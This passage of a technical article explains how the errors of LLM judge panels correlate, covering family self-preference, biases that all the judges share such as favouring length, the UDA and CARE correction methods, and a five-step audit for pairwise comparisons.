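Judges might err on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty, measured by how much 100 human annotators disagreed. The average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way explains little of the original correlation. Doubtful labels could also produce shared "errors", but on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

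Unanimous verdicts are therefore less reliable than they look. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same ability would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases.

A panel with more effective votes isn't always more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the three leading judges had only 1.4 effective votes, but their majority was right on 93.3% of 400 preference pairs. The mixed panel of 11 had 3.8 effective votes and was right on 91.5%. On a second dataset, on safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The paper's introduction states that the mixed panel had the highest accuracy overall, but the results support that only for the safety data.

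An average correlation can also hide a bloc. If five of nine judges always make the same errors and the other four err independently, only 10 of the 36 pairs are correlated, so r is about 0.28 and the formula gives 2.8 effective votes. But the five always form a majority, so the panel's verdict is no better than one judge's.

### Choosing the members

Asking one model for the same verdict several times adds very little. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts by the same Qwen3 judge. A single verdict from the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time, and the majority of five verdicts from that model was right 48.2%.

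In Kohli's panel, judges from different developers were only slightly less correlated than judges from the same developer, with average correlations of about 0.39 and 0.44 respectively. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern for 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. These percentages measure agreement on a particular wrong answer, so they can't be used as r in the formula.

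A developer with labelled examples can choose judges by the errors they make. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges provided only about two effective votes on language-inference tasks. They then formed panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members with less accurate judges that made different errors. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and increased a measure of diversity by 25% to 56%. The search covered thousands of panels, so luck may account for part of the gain in accuracy.

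### When family preference cancels

Family preference cancels only if every candidate's family has equal weight on the panel. Suppose judges from families A, B and C each add 6 points to their own family's candidate. In the average, all three candidates gain 2 points, so comparisons among them stay fair. A candidate from family D, which has no judge, gains nothing. If the panel had two judges from A and one from B, A's candidate would gain 4 points and B's would gain 2.

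Including an equal number of judges from each developer doesn't cancel self-preference if the biases differ in size. In a panel that averages scores from three judges, one each from developers A, B and C, A's judge might add 12 points to its own developer's candidate while the other two add 6 to theirs. A's candidate would then gain 4 points on average, 2 more than B's or C's. Candidates from developers with no judge on the panel would gain nothing, so the AA-Briefcase panel could favour Anthropic, OpenAI and Google over all other developers.

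Majority voting can make the imbalance worse. Suppose a panel has one judge each from families A, B and C, but none from D. Each judge always votes for its own family and otherwise picks at random between equally good answers. When A's candidate meets B's, their judges' votes cancel out and C's judge decides. When A's candidate meets D's, A needs only one of the other two votes and wins 75% of the time. Unequal representation may partly explain why panel composition changed 18.5% of outcomes in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues.

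Another option is to exclude any judge related to either candidate. This works well for pairwise choices if enough unrelated judges remain. When candidates are scored individually, however, different judges score different candidates, so a developer whose own judge is unusually strict gains an advantage because that judge doesn't score its candidate.

### Biases that every judge shares

A panel's average score has four parts:

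panel score = quality + shared bias + average of individual biases + average of random errors

Adding judges can shrink the last two parts but not the shared bias. If every judge adds 5 points for a long answer, the panel's average does too, however many judges it has. Balancing the model families on the panel doesn't remove this bias either, because it doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer.

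*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how 25 models described themselves in a questionnaire with how they behaved in 2,500 sample answers. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the answers, except those by models from their own developer, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. Across the 25 models, the model judges' verbosity ratings correlated with answer length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. The model judges seem to have treated length as verbosity more than people did.

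But the human ratings were also noisier, which lowers their correlation with any other measure. Their reliability for verbosity was only 0.31, so even a perfect measure of what people meant by verbosity could have a correlation of at most √0.31, or about 0.56, with their ratings. Correcting for this noise raises the human figure from 0.44 to about 0.79, much closer to the judges' 0.87. The study measured how wordy the raters found an answer, not whether they liked it, so it doesn't show that the judges reward length.

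Contreras found another possible shared bias in ratings of responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request. The models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. Controlling for length and formatting did not remove the link with the judges' ratings. The difference between the two correlations was barely significant, with no correction for multiple tests. Even so, Contreras is right that using more judges, checking their agreement and reversing the answers can't reveal a bias that all the judges share.

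### Adjusting judges towards their consensus

Some methods correct the scores instead of changing the panel. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, do this without human labels. In their experiments, ten models answered the same questions and judged one another's answers in pairs. Each judge's votes produced a separate set of Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates a candidate's rating after every comparison:

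new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result depends on the two candidates' current ratings, and K sets how far one comparison can move a rating. Ordinary Elo in this study used K = 32. UDA, short for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, adjusts both K and the result as follows:

1. Convert the two candidate answers, and the judge's own answer to the same question, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
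2. Measure how similar the three answers are. A candidate that closely resembles the judge's own answer may be benefiting from self-preference.
3. Feed these measurements into a small neural network, which chooses K and replaces the win or loss with a value between 0 and 1.
4. Update the judge's ratings with these values.
5. During training, adjust the network so that every judge's ratings move closer to the average of all the judges' ordinary Elo ratings.

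Suppose two candidates have equal ratings, so the expected result is 0.5, and the judge votes for its own answer. Ordinary Elo raises that answer's rating by 32 × 0.5 = 16 points. If the network reduces K to 10 and the result to 0.7, the rating rises by only 2 points.

The researchers trained the network on 500 questions and tested it on 100 new ones with human preferences. Before the correction, judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average from the other judges. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. This narrowing is weak evidence of fairness, since the training directly rewards agreement. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ones also rose from 0.65 to 0.81. This is better evidence, although it covers only ten candidates.

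A simple average of the judges' uncorrected ratings did better still, with a correlation of 0.89. Anyone who already has all ten judges' votes could therefore just average them. UDA may be more useful to a developer who can afford only one judge, because the trained network doesn't need the other judges' votes.

### When the consensus is wrong

UDA has no way to tell a biased consensus from a correct one. Zhang and colleagues describe its effect with a simplified formula:

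new bias = α × judge's old bias + (1 − α) × average bias of all judges

Here α is the share of its own bias that a judge keeps. Suppose nine of ten judges overrate a wordy model by 100 points and the tenth rates it correctly, so the average bias is 90. With α = 0.3, the nine judges' bias falls only to 93, while the accurate judge's bias rises from 0 to 63. The judges now agree more closely, but the panel is no more accurate because the average bias is still 90.

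The researchers acknowledge that UDA could reinforce a bias that most judges share. They also found that agreement between judges can increase while accuracy falls. When they removed the measurements involving the judge's own answer, the judges' ratings became even more alike, but their average correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, compared with 0.65 for the uncorrected ratings. The target didn't cause this drop, because the average of the uncorrected ratings still matched human ratings well.

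In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate quality from biases that judges share, such as a liking for length. For numerical scores, their method looks for hidden factors that make the judges' scores rise and fall together. It treats the strongest factor as quality and the others as biases, then weights the judges accordingly. Across 12 benchmarks, versions of the method reduced error by up to 26.8%. But if length affected the scores more strongly than quality did, the method would treat length as quality. Where this is a risk, the researchers suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which factor represents quality.

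Better weighting can't supply information that the judges lack. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and also estimating each judge's typical mistakes from the votes alone. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

### An audit in five steps

A developer can check a panel for these problems before relying on its verdicts. The steps below are for pairwise comparisons.

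1. Cross judges with candidates. Have every judge compare every pair of candidates, including its own answers, and add at least one judge unrelated to any of them. With three candidates, four judges and 300 questions, this takes 3 × 4 × 300 = 3,600 comparisons. Use the same-candidate comparison to look for family preference.

2. Swap the answer order. Running every comparison both ways doubles the total to 7,200. Report how often the winner changes. In the study by Yang, Hou and Yang, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Check how the software handles unreadable verdicts too. In one of their experiments, it counted an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A, which can create a position bias that has nothing to do with the judge.

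3. Add matched controls. The final matching has to wait for the reference labels, but collecting and judging the other models' answers now ensures that everything uses the same questions and settings.

4. Anchor the results on a human-labelled sample. Hide the model names, cover every pair of candidates, and include some unanimous verdicts, since these can contain errors that the whole panel shares. The same labels can test every judge and provide references for the matched controls. With 200 labelled pairs, the margin of error for a judge that is right 80% of the time is about 5.5 percentage points either way. That is enough to find a large shared error but not a self-preference of 2 points. The sample also gives an estimate of r.

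5. Report results by judge. Show each judge's support for each candidate, its error rate on the human-labelled sample, and how the ranking changes without that judge. Give r alongside the number of judges. When testing whether one candidate is better, treat each question as one observation, however many judges voted on it. In one test with ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, counting every vote separately made 79% of comparisons statistically significant, compared with 52% when each question counted once.
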